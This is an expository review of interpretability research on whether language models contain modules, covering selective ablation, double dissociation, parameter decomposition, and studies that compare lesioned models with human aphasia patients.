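Attribution patching often finds the right region. Park and Jo found that multiplying activations by gradients pointed to the same tokens and layers as causal tracing in all four of their main models, and Guo and colleagues consider attribution patching accurate enough to replace tracing. It is less good at choosing individual connections. Li and Janson compared their own search method with a version of attribution patching that scores connections. Their method also uses gradients, but computes them while connections are partly ablated. On two tasks in GPT-2 small, it found circuits that matched the full model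 more closely than attribution patching's circuits of the same size. Attribution patching is therefore most useful for choosing which components to test with full patching, as long as the experimenter also tests some with low scores.

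## Inferring modules from selective damage

A set of components can matter for a task without being a module. Researchers use "module" in at least three senses: a set of components that does one job, a set that shares few components with the sets behind other jobs, and a set whose removal doesn't harm other abilities. A set can meet one definition but not another. For example, the duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small do one job, marking repetition, but any task that involves repeated words might rely on them. Similarly, removing one set can disrupt another that shares no components with it, if the first supplies the second's input.

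Transformers have built-in divisions, such as layers and heads, but their design doesn't assign grammar to one part and arithmetic to another, so any modules for such abilities must come from training. The usual evidence for these modules is selective damage, where an ablation harms one ability but not others.

### Single and double dissociation

Suppose ablating some heads ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves its grammar intact. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. The heads might be specific to arithmetic, but arithmetic might also be more sensitive to damage. If both tasks used the same resource, and arithmetic needed 80% of it while grammar needed 40%, any damage that left 60% would stop arithmetic but not grammar.

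In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed animals that lost visual discrimination after damage to the temporal lobe but could still tell objects apart by touch. He pointed out that vision might simply be more vulnerable to damage than touch, so he asked for a lesion elsewhere that impaired touch and spared vision. He called the combination a double dissociation.

Tim Shallice refined the comparison in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). Let $D_{A1}$ be the harm that damage to part A does to task 1, and so on. The comparisons that matter are between lesions, within each task:

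$$D_{A1}>D_{B1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{B2}>D_{A2}$$

If A and B only supplied a shared resource, the lesion that removed more of it would do at least as much harm to both tasks, so the two inequalities could not both hold.

### Retrieval heads and recall heads

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, ran this kind of test on attention heads. They had GPT-4o break 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with one of eight functions, including retrieval (finding information in the prompt) and recall (producing a fact learned in training). They then trained a classifier to recognise the function from the heads' outputs and selected the heads that contributed most to its decisions.

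They then masked those heads by shrinking their outputs to a thousandth of normal size. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed close to the intact model's answer in wording or meaning.

| Heads masked | Llama-3.1-8B: retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B: recall | Qwen3-8B: retrieval | Qwen3-8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
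| Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

Qwen3-8B shows a double dissociation. Masking its retrieval heads harmed recall no more than masking random heads did, and masking its recall heads barely affected retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B shows only a single dissociation. Masking its recall heads spared most retrieval answers, but masking its retrieval heads disturbed recall slightly more than masking the recall heads did.

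Recall in Llama may depend on retrieval. The prompts included the earlier small questions and their answers, so the model may have had to find the subject there before it could recall anything about it. The result also depends on the measure. On COMET, a machine translation score for how well one text matches another, Llama's recall answers scored 72 with the retrieval heads masked and 57 with the recall heads masked, which would make this a double dissociation too. Neither measure is a test of whether the answers were right.

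Heads that are informative for a classifier do not always affect the model's answers more than random heads do. For logical reasoning in Qwen3-8B, 21.9% of answers stayed the same after Ma and colleagues masked the selected heads, and 20.3% after they masked random ones.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

The most extensive search for modules in language models covers 46 tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, grouped the tasks into four domains, each of which relies on a different brain network in humans:

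- Language has eight tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are".
- Formal reasoning has 20, covering arithmetic, logic and short computer programs.
- Physical reasoning has nine, such as whether an object floats.
- Social reasoning has nine, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

Each problem came in two versions that differed in one detail and had different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the right answer at the last token of the prompt. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was 1,311 in the smallest of their six models (24 billion parameters) and 2,523 in the largest (123 billion).

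They measured the overlap between two tasks' sets, $A$ and $B$, as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the sets are equal in size, two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. Random sets would share 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps came close to recovering the four domains. It scored 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

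Han and colleagues also ablated the neurons, because overlap does not show what the neurons do. While the model worked on one task, they set the top neurons for a different task to the values those neurons would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. They never ablated a task's own top neurons, because a large drop in that case would prove little.

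| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Own neurons ablated: drop on same domain | Own neurons ablated: drop on other domains | Other domains' neurons ablated: drop on this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

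All six models showed the same overall pattern. The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain task pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to 19.1 points. Language has the clearest boundary and social reasoning the weakest. The ablation results for social reasoning were not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

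One example shows the double dissociation in written answers. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the physics was still right but the answer contained errors such as "entangment". After they zeroed the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons, the grammar was fine but the physics was wrong.

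### Selective damage or large damage

The size of the damage depends on the replacement value. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation. Each cell gives the percentage-point drop on the same domain, then on other domains.

| Neurons ablated | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
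| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods caused selective damage, but mean and zero ablation caused much less than counterfactual values did. Mean and zero ablation only remove the neurons' contribution, and the model loses at most 8.5 points. Counterfactual values also push the model toward the wrong answer. These neurons can therefore change an answer, but the model mostly works without them. Other neurons may carry the same information, or later components may compensate for the loss.

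Ablating more neurons causes more damage, but the damage is less selective. Replacing the top 5% of neurons with counterfactual values lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy by 43.0 points on the same domain and 16.6 points on the others. So far in this study, no ablation has removed an ability while leaving the rest of the model nearly unaffected.

### What the choice of neurons and tasks builds in

Comparing two versions of a problem hides whatever they have in common. A neuron that helps the model parse any question has nearly the same value in both versions, so its score is close to zero and it never enters a task's set. Counterfactual ablation also misses such a neuron's effect, because it replaces the neuron's value with an almost identical one. Both steps can make domains look more separate than they are. Mean and zero ablation do change such neurons, and the damage to other domains stayed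 small, which partly addresses this concern. But these methods were applied only to neurons that had already passed the selection.

The choice of tasks also makes high overlap within domains more likely. Several arithmetic tasks use the same operations in digits and in words, and five of the eight language tasks test whether a noun or verb has the right grammatical number. Seven physical tasks share a template with two worked examples.

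To check whether similar wording could explain the domains, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways and ran the same clustering on each. The scores were 0.12 for shared vocabulary, 0.36 for averaged word meanings, 0.39 for sentence meanings and 0.04 for Qwen2.5-32B's own token embeddings, all well below the 0.78 from neuron overlap. Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for each kind of similarity, although the effect was much smaller with the sentence measure (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the others (0.38 to 0.47).

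These controls compare prompts, not answers. The neuron scores depend on the difference between two candidate answers at the final token. Arithmetic answers are numbers and emotion answers are feelings, so tasks could share neurons because they have the same type of answer rather than because they require the same type of reasoning. Mathematics and code tasks shared many neurons even though some of the code tasks have words as answers, which is some evidence against this explanation. A direct test would vary the type of answer within each domain.

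Han and colleagues used GPT-2 small as another control. It scored 77% on language but only 3%, 5% and 9% on formal, physical and social reasoning. The reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from guessing because the model tended to choose the same answer for both versions of a problem. Overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but most of this effect disappeared when they left out the language tasks. They conclude that the reasoning domains appear only in models that can solve the problems. GPT-2 small is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models and was not trained to follow instructions, so an early checkpoint of one of the large models would be a closer comparison.

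Han and colleagues suggest that using separate neurons keeps computations from interfering with one another. Nothing in a model's training penalises active neurons, so energy costs, a common explanation for specialisation in the brain, cannot explain it here.

### Units that respond to language

Researchers can also select units by what activates them, as neuroscientists do with brain scans. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) gave models 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 lists of twelve made-up words. Each unit was one entry of the residual stream after one layer, so Llama-3-8B had 131,072 units. They used a t-test to rank units by how reliably each was more active for sentences than for lists, then ablated the top 1%.

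The intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After the ablation, Mistral 7B repeated the word "fool" instead, while removing random units left its answer unchanged. Across ten models, ablating a selected 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, but ablating random units had little effect.

When AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same approach to other abilities, they found specialised units for demanding reasoning in three of the ten models and for reasoning about other people's beliefs in four.

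Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that the language units form a language network. The selection may have picked up outlier units, whose values are up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and zeroing those would ruin the model's language along with its other abilities. Large values alone should not get a unit selected, because multiplying a unit's values by a constant does not change the result of a t-test. But an outlier whose values differ slightly and consistently between sentences and made-up words could still rank near the top. A better experiment would compare the damage with that from ablating random units with similarly large values, or use mean ablation instead of zeroing.

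As with super weights, the garbled text is weak evidence of specificity, because a model that can only write "fool" could not write the answer to a sum either. The language neurons that Han and colleagues found are better evidence, because other abilities remained without them.

### Sharing parts and sharing abilities

Hanna and colleagues looked for a language module by comparing whole circuits. They chose five tasks about the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, and five that use language for something else, such as naming a capital city. For each task in each of five models (2 to 8 billion parameters), they found the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance.

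If language had its own module, circuits for the form tasks should share many of their connections. The median overlap was only 15% between two form tasks, compared with 11% between two of the other tasks and 11% between a form task and one of the others. Most of the shared connections were between MLP blocks, all of which appeared in every circuit.

Testing what the circuits can do gave a different result. Hanna and colleagues measured each circuit's faithfulness on the other tasks, replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than replacing every activation.

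When a circuit from one form task was tested on another form task, the median score was 0.11. The median within the other group was 0.14, and the medians between the groups were 0.01 and 0.05. These scores are all low, but clustering them separated the form tasks from the rest. The separation was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or neurons instead of connections.

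These findings seem to conflict with the clear language domain that Han and colleagues report. The size of the sets explains part of the difference. A circuit that keeps 85% of performance needs many weakly involved parts, and Hanna and colleagues' neuron circuits contained a substantial share of the model. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from 0.1% to 5% of neurons, overlap within domains fell from 4.3 to 1.4 times the overlap across domains. The choice of language tasks probably matters too. Many of Han and colleagues' tasks test agreement, and a model could have a module for agreement without having one for language. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement share units in seven models.

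In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a small transformer, with 58 million parameters, to edit strings in ten ways, such as copying, reversing or repeating them. For each operation, they found a circuit that used between 13% and 39% of the activations, and they mean-ablated the rest.

The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether one could do the other's task. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols overlapped by 42%, against about 9% expected by chance. Yet the reversing circuit got only 1% of swaps right, and the swapping circuit got 27% of reversals right. The circuit for repeating a string copied strings correctly 90% of the time, but the copying circuit could not repeat a string at all.

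Mondorf and colleagues also combined the circuits for repeating and reversing. Separately, the two circuits got 6% and 0% accuracy on "echo", which repeats only the last symbol. Together they got 78%. They present this as a sign of some modularity, but the combined circuit's accuracy on reversal was 10%, down from 96% for the reversing circuit alone. Adding parts should not make independent modules lose abilities. The ablation may have caused the drop, because it gave everything outside the combined circuit average values from the repeating task.

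### Double dissociation without modules

A double dissociation rules out a single shared resource, but it does not prove that modules exist. Suppose four units contribute to two tasks, and each task works if its contributions add up to at least 6:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Task 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Removing units 1 and 2 leaves task 1 with 3, so it fails, and task 2 with 7, so it still works. Removing units 3 and 4 does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, although every unit serves both tasks. Selecting the top two units for each task would give sets with no overlap, but selecting all four would give identical sets. A graded system like this would produce the falling contrast that Han and colleagues saw as they included more neurons, although larger sets also overlap more by chance. Shallice himself warned in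 1988 that systems without modules could produce double dissociations.

In 1993, Plaut and Shallice damaged a neural network that read words by way of their meaning. A direct pathway led from spelling to meaning, and a clean-up pathway corrected errors in the meaning. Concrete words such as "desk" had many more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the clean-up. Damage to the direct pathway impaired the reading of abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up pathway impaired the reading of concrete words more, even though neither pathway was a module for either kind of word.

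In "Double dissociation without modularity" (1995), Plaut added that lesions of the same size in the same network could have quite different effects. Two patients with opposite deficits might therefore reflect chance differences in damage more than the structure of the mind.

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater replied in the same year that many double dissociations in such simulations arose because the networks were small, so a few units could matter a lot by accident. The effects tended to disappear in larger networks that distributed processing over many units. Another answer is that Plaut and Shallice's pathways did have different functions, as the double dissociation correctly showed. On this view, the mistake would have been to label the pathways "concrete" and "abstract".

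Accidental damage is a minor worry for language models, because researchers can repeat an ablation on many tasks. Han and colleagues averaged over 2,070 pairings of tasks and always tested neurons on a task other than the one used to select them. Researchers can still mislabel what a group of neurons does. If the "physical reasoning" neurons turned out to be involved in selecting between opposites such as "floats" and "sinks", their label would be wrong even though the dissociation was real.

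### Using ablation to define the parts

All of these experiments start from units that the architecture supplies, such as heads or neurons. A module might instead cut across them. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use ablation to find the units themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

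$$W=\sum_c u_cv_c^\top+\Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. It works as follows:

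1. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount.
3. It picks some masks at random and others by searching for the combination that changes the output most.
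4. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance estimates so that the output stays the same under all these masks, with as few important subcomponents as possible.

The adversarial search in step 3 keeps the method from dismissing parts that look useless only when removed together. Suppose subcomponent A adds 3 to a logit and B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the logit, so the method has to count both as important. If a component has a backup, the method has to count at least one of the two as important, because removing both would change the output.

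Braun and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 subcomponents, and on average 205 of them (2.1%) were important for any one token. Many have a recognisable role. For example, one responds to the word "it", and another to words about position in time, such as "December". Giving the method up to four times as much capacity did not increase the number of subcomponents it used, which suggests that it was not just dividing the model into ever finer categories.

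In the attention blocks, most of the subcomponents examined spread across several heads. If these subcomponents are the real units, ablating a single head removes parts of many mechanisms but no complete mechanism, which could explain why the effects are often hard to interpret.

The decomposition is far from exact. The original model has a loss of 2.71. With random masks, the loss rises to 2.84, about what the model reached after 27% of its training. Keeping only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 raises it to 3.02, equivalent to 8% of training. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25.3. Masking certain combinations of subcomponents that the method marks as unimportant can therefore ruin the output. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable,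 and the attack is severe, since it can adjust thousands of subcomponents at every token.

VPD also assumes from the start that a network is somewhat modular, meaning that it does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input. Otherwise there would be no separate parts to find. The small share of subcomponents needed for each token supports this assumption, insofar as the reduced model still behaves like the original. Braun and colleagues also changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing its subcomponents by hand. But the parts they found are small and specific, closer to "responds to the word *it*" than to "does physical reasoning". Nobody has yet shown whether such parts group into the broad domains that selective damage suggests.

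## Comparing damaged language models with damaged brains

Neurologists infer that the brain has modules from patients whose injuries harm one ability and spare others. Several research teams have applied this method to language models. They damage a model, give it a test designed for people with aphasia, and compare its errors with those of patients. Some teams report a close match, while others report almost none.

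### From single patients to maps of symptoms

Broca in 1861 and Wernicke in 1874 each linked a language disorder to damage in a particular part of the brain, and clinicians still name the disorders after them. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often drop function words and word endings, but they understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little of substance, use wrong words and sounds, and understand others poorly. Those with conduction aphasia mainly struggle to repeat what they hear, and those with anomic aphasia mainly struggle to find words. A stroke usually causes the damage that leads to aphasia.

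A single patient is weak evidence for what a brain region does, so modern studies combine data from many. In the simplest approach described in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, researchers overlay the scans of patients who share a deficit to find damage they have in common. A more formal approach divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tests whether damage to each one is associated with the deficit. Newer methods analyse many voxels together, or estimate which nerve pathways and networks the injury has disconnected.

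Testing one voxel at a time assumes that damage to each voxel is independent of damage to the others. Strokes violate this because a blocked artery cuts off blood to all the tissue it supplies. Suppose damage to either half of area A causes a deficit and area B has nothing to do with it. Ten patients have strokes in one half of A and ten in the other, and all 20 strokes also reach B because the same artery supplies it. Another 20 patients have strokes elsewhere. Every patient with the deficit has damage in B, but only half have damage in any given voxel of A, so the analysis wrongly links the deficit most strongly to B.

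Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured this error using scans from 581 stroke patients. Nobody knows the true location of a real function, so they simulated functions with known locations. They picked a voxel, labelled every patient whose stroke had damaged it as impaired, and checked whether the standard analysis identified that voxel. Over 90,469 voxels, the centre of the area it identified was off by 15.7 mm on average, enough to be in a different region. The errors followed the arteries, so adding patients would only reinforce them.

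Mah and colleagues also simulated a deficit caused by damage to either of two separate areas. The standard analysis attributed the deficit mostly to a third area in another lobe. A classifier that used all voxels at once found both true areas. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* likewise reports smaller errors for methods that analyse areas together.

### Arteries, distant effects and recovery

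A stroke can damage several brain regions together because they share an artery, whereas an experimenter can choose exactly which parts of a model to damage. Bair and colleagues zeroed random subsets of heads and estimated each head's effect by regression, in effect mapping symptoms with lesions that were independent by design. Damage can still be correlated if researchers choose components by a score. Many of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt ranked highest for induction also carried function vectors, and ablating them together initially led to the wrong explanation for the damage.

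A brain injury can also cut pathways and deprive distant regions of their input. Ablation has distant effects too, since every later component receives an altered input, but an experimenter can hold those components at their normal values and measure how much damage remains. Unlike with a stroke, the experimenter can also control the timing of the damage, for example by disabling an attention head while the model reads a question and restoring it while the model answers.

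Recovery makes patients' symptoms harder to interpret. The 278 people with aphasia in one study (described below) had had their strokes 3.9 years earlier on average, and up to 19 years earlier, so their symptoms reflect both the injury and years of relearning. A model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so the self-repair seen in models is immediate and involves no learning. Retraining is a closer counterpart to recovery. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) damaged experts in a mixture-of-experts model and then retrained the surviving parts, which restored some of the model's language ability.

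Ablation can put a model in a state that never occurred during training. A stroke also leaves the brain in an unfamiliar state, but the patient has usually had time to adapt before anyone maps the symptoms. An ablated model is tested without a chance to adapt, so some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar state rather than from the loss of the ablated part.

### Matching models to patients

In *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2025) had a damaged Chinese-language model describe the "Cookie Theft" picture, a standard test for aphasia. They compared its output with descriptions by 51 Mandarin-speaking patients, using one score for shared words and another for similar meaning. Disabling a single layer or attention head produced text closest to the descriptions by patients with Wernicke's aphasia.

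Wang and Li also zeroed the most important 1% of weights in each of 224 parts of the model. The damage resembled Broca's aphasia in 16 parts, Wernicke's aphasia in five, and global aphasia (a severe loss of most language abilities) in three. They conclude that Broca's aphasia is the hardest to reproduce, because it required damage to the most parts. But if they damaged each part separately, the same count would mean Broca-like output was the most common of the three.

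This scoring always produces a closest group, even when no group is close. For single layers, the average score for shared words was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for all three types of aphasia. The damage matched to global aphasia made the model print random symbols such as "t-000}", which looks more like a machine failure than a language disorder.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, used patients' speech to choose what to damage. They trained models on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked neurons or experts by how much they contributed to this training. They then disabled the highest-ranked ones by zeroing their outputs or overwriting their weights with random numbers. On the parts of a clinical test that work as text, this caused more systematic, aphasia-like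 decline than random damage of equal size. However, the components that contribute most when a model learns to imitate patients may not be the ones whose loss causes the symptoms. In addition, the test's overall score measures the severity of aphasia, not its type.

### Naming pictures

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the naming patterns of individual patients with aphasia. They gave LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test. They analysed only the 158 pictures that the intact model named correctly. A classifier labelled each answer as correct, no response or one of five kinds of error. The damaged model's errors included "corn" for peas, "pair" for a pear and the invented word "sassd" for a tractor.

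They damaged one layer at a time by adding noise to its weights:

$$w'=w\,(1+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad 1.1\le\sigma\le2.0$$

The noise was typically larger than the weight. About 18% of the affected weights changed sign at the lowest strength, and about 31% did at the highest. The 40 layers, ten noise strengths and ten proportions of affected units gave 4,000 settings, each run with 50 random draws.

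For each of 278 patients, Yang and colleagues then looked for the run that best matched the patient's answers. A category counted as matched if the run and the patient differed by no more than expected between two tests of the same person. The best run matched at least six of the seven categories for 97.8% of patients, and all seven for 79.5%.

These figures are high partly because each patient's match is the best of 200,000 runs. When Yang and colleagues used the median over the 50 draws instead of the best, the first figure fell to 55.8%. In another check, they drew only five settings at random, and at least one matched six or more categories for 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% for artificial profiles that mixed the counts for each category independently. The model's errors therefore tend to occur in somewhat realistic combinations. But when five matching categories were enough,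 the artificial profiles did slightly better (63.4% against 62.7%).

The kind of error depended on which layer was damaged. Damage to early layers mostly left the model unable to answer, while damage to middle and upper layers more often produced words related in meaning to the right one. Heavy damage to the last layers produced invented words. Average accuracy was 20.2% with damage to the first layer and 71.9% with damage to the last.

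The damaged model rarely replaced the right word with a real word that merely sounds like it. Some patients often make this error, and among those who make it most, it accounts for about 38% of answers. In the model, it averaged no more than about 8.4%, even in the most susceptible layer, and a search over settings did not eliminate the difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does not look up words by sound, so damage yields an invented word instead of a similar-sounding real one.

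Noise also gave better matches than zeroing. In an earlier group of 81 patients, noise matched at least six categories for 80.7% of patients, while two versions of zeroing did so for 56.2% and 54.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to noise causing partial rather than complete loss of function. But zeroing has no adjustable strength, so it also offers fewer settings to search.

### Zeroing seven weight matrices

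In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged models broadly and recorded whatever symptoms appeared, rather than looking for matches. They used five Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with about 1 billion parameters each. In every layer, they targeted seven weight matrices one at a time. Four are the attention block's query, key, value and output matrices. The other three are the MLP block's gate and up matrices, which produce the neuron values, and its down-projection matrix.

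They set 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in the chosen matrix to zero, picking the weights at random. The models then answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, which asks them to write short passages, answer questions about words and sentences, and repeat phrases. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 symptoms. The four severity levels above zero produced 112,426 scored answers.

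Attention and MLP damage caused similar amounts of harm. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention damage and 59.4% after MLP damage. The mix of symptoms differed more. If $r_k$ is the share of answers with symptom $k$, the distance between the two profiles is

$$\delta=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{21}\big(r_k^{\text{MLP}}-r_k^{\text{attention}}\big)^2}$$

The distance between MLP and attention damage was 3.7 percentage points overall, and 8.1 when the whole matrix was set to zero. After MLP damage, answers were more often unclear, formulaic or off topic. Of the 35 ways to split the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the split between MLP and attention gave the largest distance, which is good evidence that the difference is real.

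The difference between the profiles for attention damage and MLP damage is also small, about the same as the change from one severity level to the next. A classifier trained on four models and tested on the fifth distinguished the two types of damage with only 55.3% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%.

Roll and colleagues also say that attention damage disproportionately harms fluency and phonology (the sounds of words, judged here from malformed words in text), but their paired comparison does not fully support this. False starts, one of the fluency symptoms, were about 1 percentage point more common after MLP damage. Scores for individual symptoms also depended on the scorer. When another model rescored a sample, the distance between key and MLP damage was similar, but the differences in individual symptoms tended to be in the opposite direction.

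### Depth, size and controls

Damage to earlier layers had more effect. Some grammatical symptoms, such as missing function words, peaked with damage to the very first layers, and several symptoms of unclear or wrong meaning peaked in the first half. Phonological and fluency symptoms peaked about 60% of the way through, and damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. These later peaks are less certain than they look, because Roll and colleagues scaled each symptom to its own range, and phonological symptoms appeared in only about 0.2% of answers.

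Larger models were harder to damage. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, disabling a component in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. When Roll and colleagues damaged several layers together, zeroing 25% of the gate weights caused repetitive loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for the key weights. They did not repeat the full experiment at this size, so the depth pattern and the finer differences between matrices have been shown only in small models.

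In Gemma, zeroing the key matrices in the first 13 layers cut the average answer from 27.4 words to 2.9, while zeroing the same number of random weights as a control left it at 27.3. Yet in a closely related comparison, similar shares of answers had at least one symptom (80% and 83%). Targeted damage clearly differs from random damage, but counting symptoms does not capture the difference well.

Setting the removed weights to their overall mean gave results close to those from setting them to zero, but the mean was so near zero that the two interventions were almost identical. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the replacement value doesn't matter, and using the mean of each row or column considerably changed the difference between key and MLP damage. None of these replacements is mean ablation in the usual sense, which preserves a component's average output.

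### How the symptoms compare with people's

Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 transcripts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded interviews, in the same way as the damaged models' answers. They took 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. Meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the transcripts and 14.4% of the models' answers. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of the transcripts and 0.3% of the answers. Repetition was more common in the models' answers, at 43.4%, than in the transcripts, at 10.9%.

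People's symptoms also tended to occur together. In a smaller set scored by speech-language experts, 33 pairs of symptoms had at least a modest association in people, compared with three in models. Of the 306 human texts, 50 met the definition of a classical syndrome, while none of the 255 model texts did.

The damage may not have caused most of these differences, because the table compares people telling stories with models writing short passages. Each figure is the average percentage of texts that show a symptom in that category.

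| Symptoms | Intact models | Damaged models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, formulaic or off topic | 32.3 | 33.4 | 14.2 |
| Semantic | 4.4 | 4.3 | 18.3 |
| Syntactic | 1.1 | 1.3 | 17.7 |
| Fluency | 0.0 | 1.3 | 15.0 |
| Phonological | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

On average, the damaged models barely differed from the intact ones. Even before damage, the small models repeated themselves and drifted off topic, partly because they always chose the most probable next token. The averages also include mild damage and damage to late layers, both of which had little effect. The averages therefore show mainly that small models write unlike people. To compare the effects of injury, researchers should first subtract the intact models' scores from the damaged models' scores, and the scores of speakers without aphasia from those of speakers with it.

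Some profiles looked alike. After Roll and colleagues subtracted each group's average, the profile for damage to the attention keys had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with that of anomic aphasia. But it also had a similarity of 0.70 with the profile of people without aphasia.

### Searching for heads that produce a syndrome

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, reports much greater success. Its researchers trained a classifier to assign a text to one of five classes: normal speech, conduction or anomic aphasia, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, or "model scrambles". They built the last class from 259 machine failures, such as loops and stray brackets, and it keeps the search from mistaking such failures for aphasia. The classifier was right 83.3% of the time on new transcripts.

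The researchers asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They then searched for heads to zero:

1. Ablate each head alone and rank the heads by the probability the classifier gives to the target type.
2. Ablate the top heads together, adding more until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore any heads that are not needed to keep it above 0.5.

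They tried this in seven models, on both tasks and with three targets (any aphasia, Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia), making 42 settings. The search reached its target in 38 of them. The method of *Emergent modularity in large language models*, which zeroes important weights and compares texts by similarity, reached it in two.

Most of this gap comes from the classifier. When the classifier guided a search over weights instead of heads, the search succeeded in 25 settings. A search over heads that used a similarity score in place of the classifier succeeded in only two. The comparison favours the new method, though, because the same classifier is also used to judge success. Human experts agreed with the classifier's label on 90% of the damaged models' answers, which provides a partial check.

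The search can require ablating many heads. In Llama-2-13B-chat, ablating 101 of 1,600 heads turned the Cinderella story into "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier gave this output a 0.89 probability of being Broca's aphasia.

The heads chosen for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia overlapped. For the same model and task, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set were also in the other set, and overall the sets shared about three times as many heads as expected by chance. When removing a head made the text more like one type of aphasia, it nearly always made it more like the other (a median rank correlation of 0.93). The researchers conclude that the mechanisms behind the two types are entangled. A simpler possibility is that the search mostly finds heads whose removal makes any text worse, since moving away from normal speech can raise the probability of both types.

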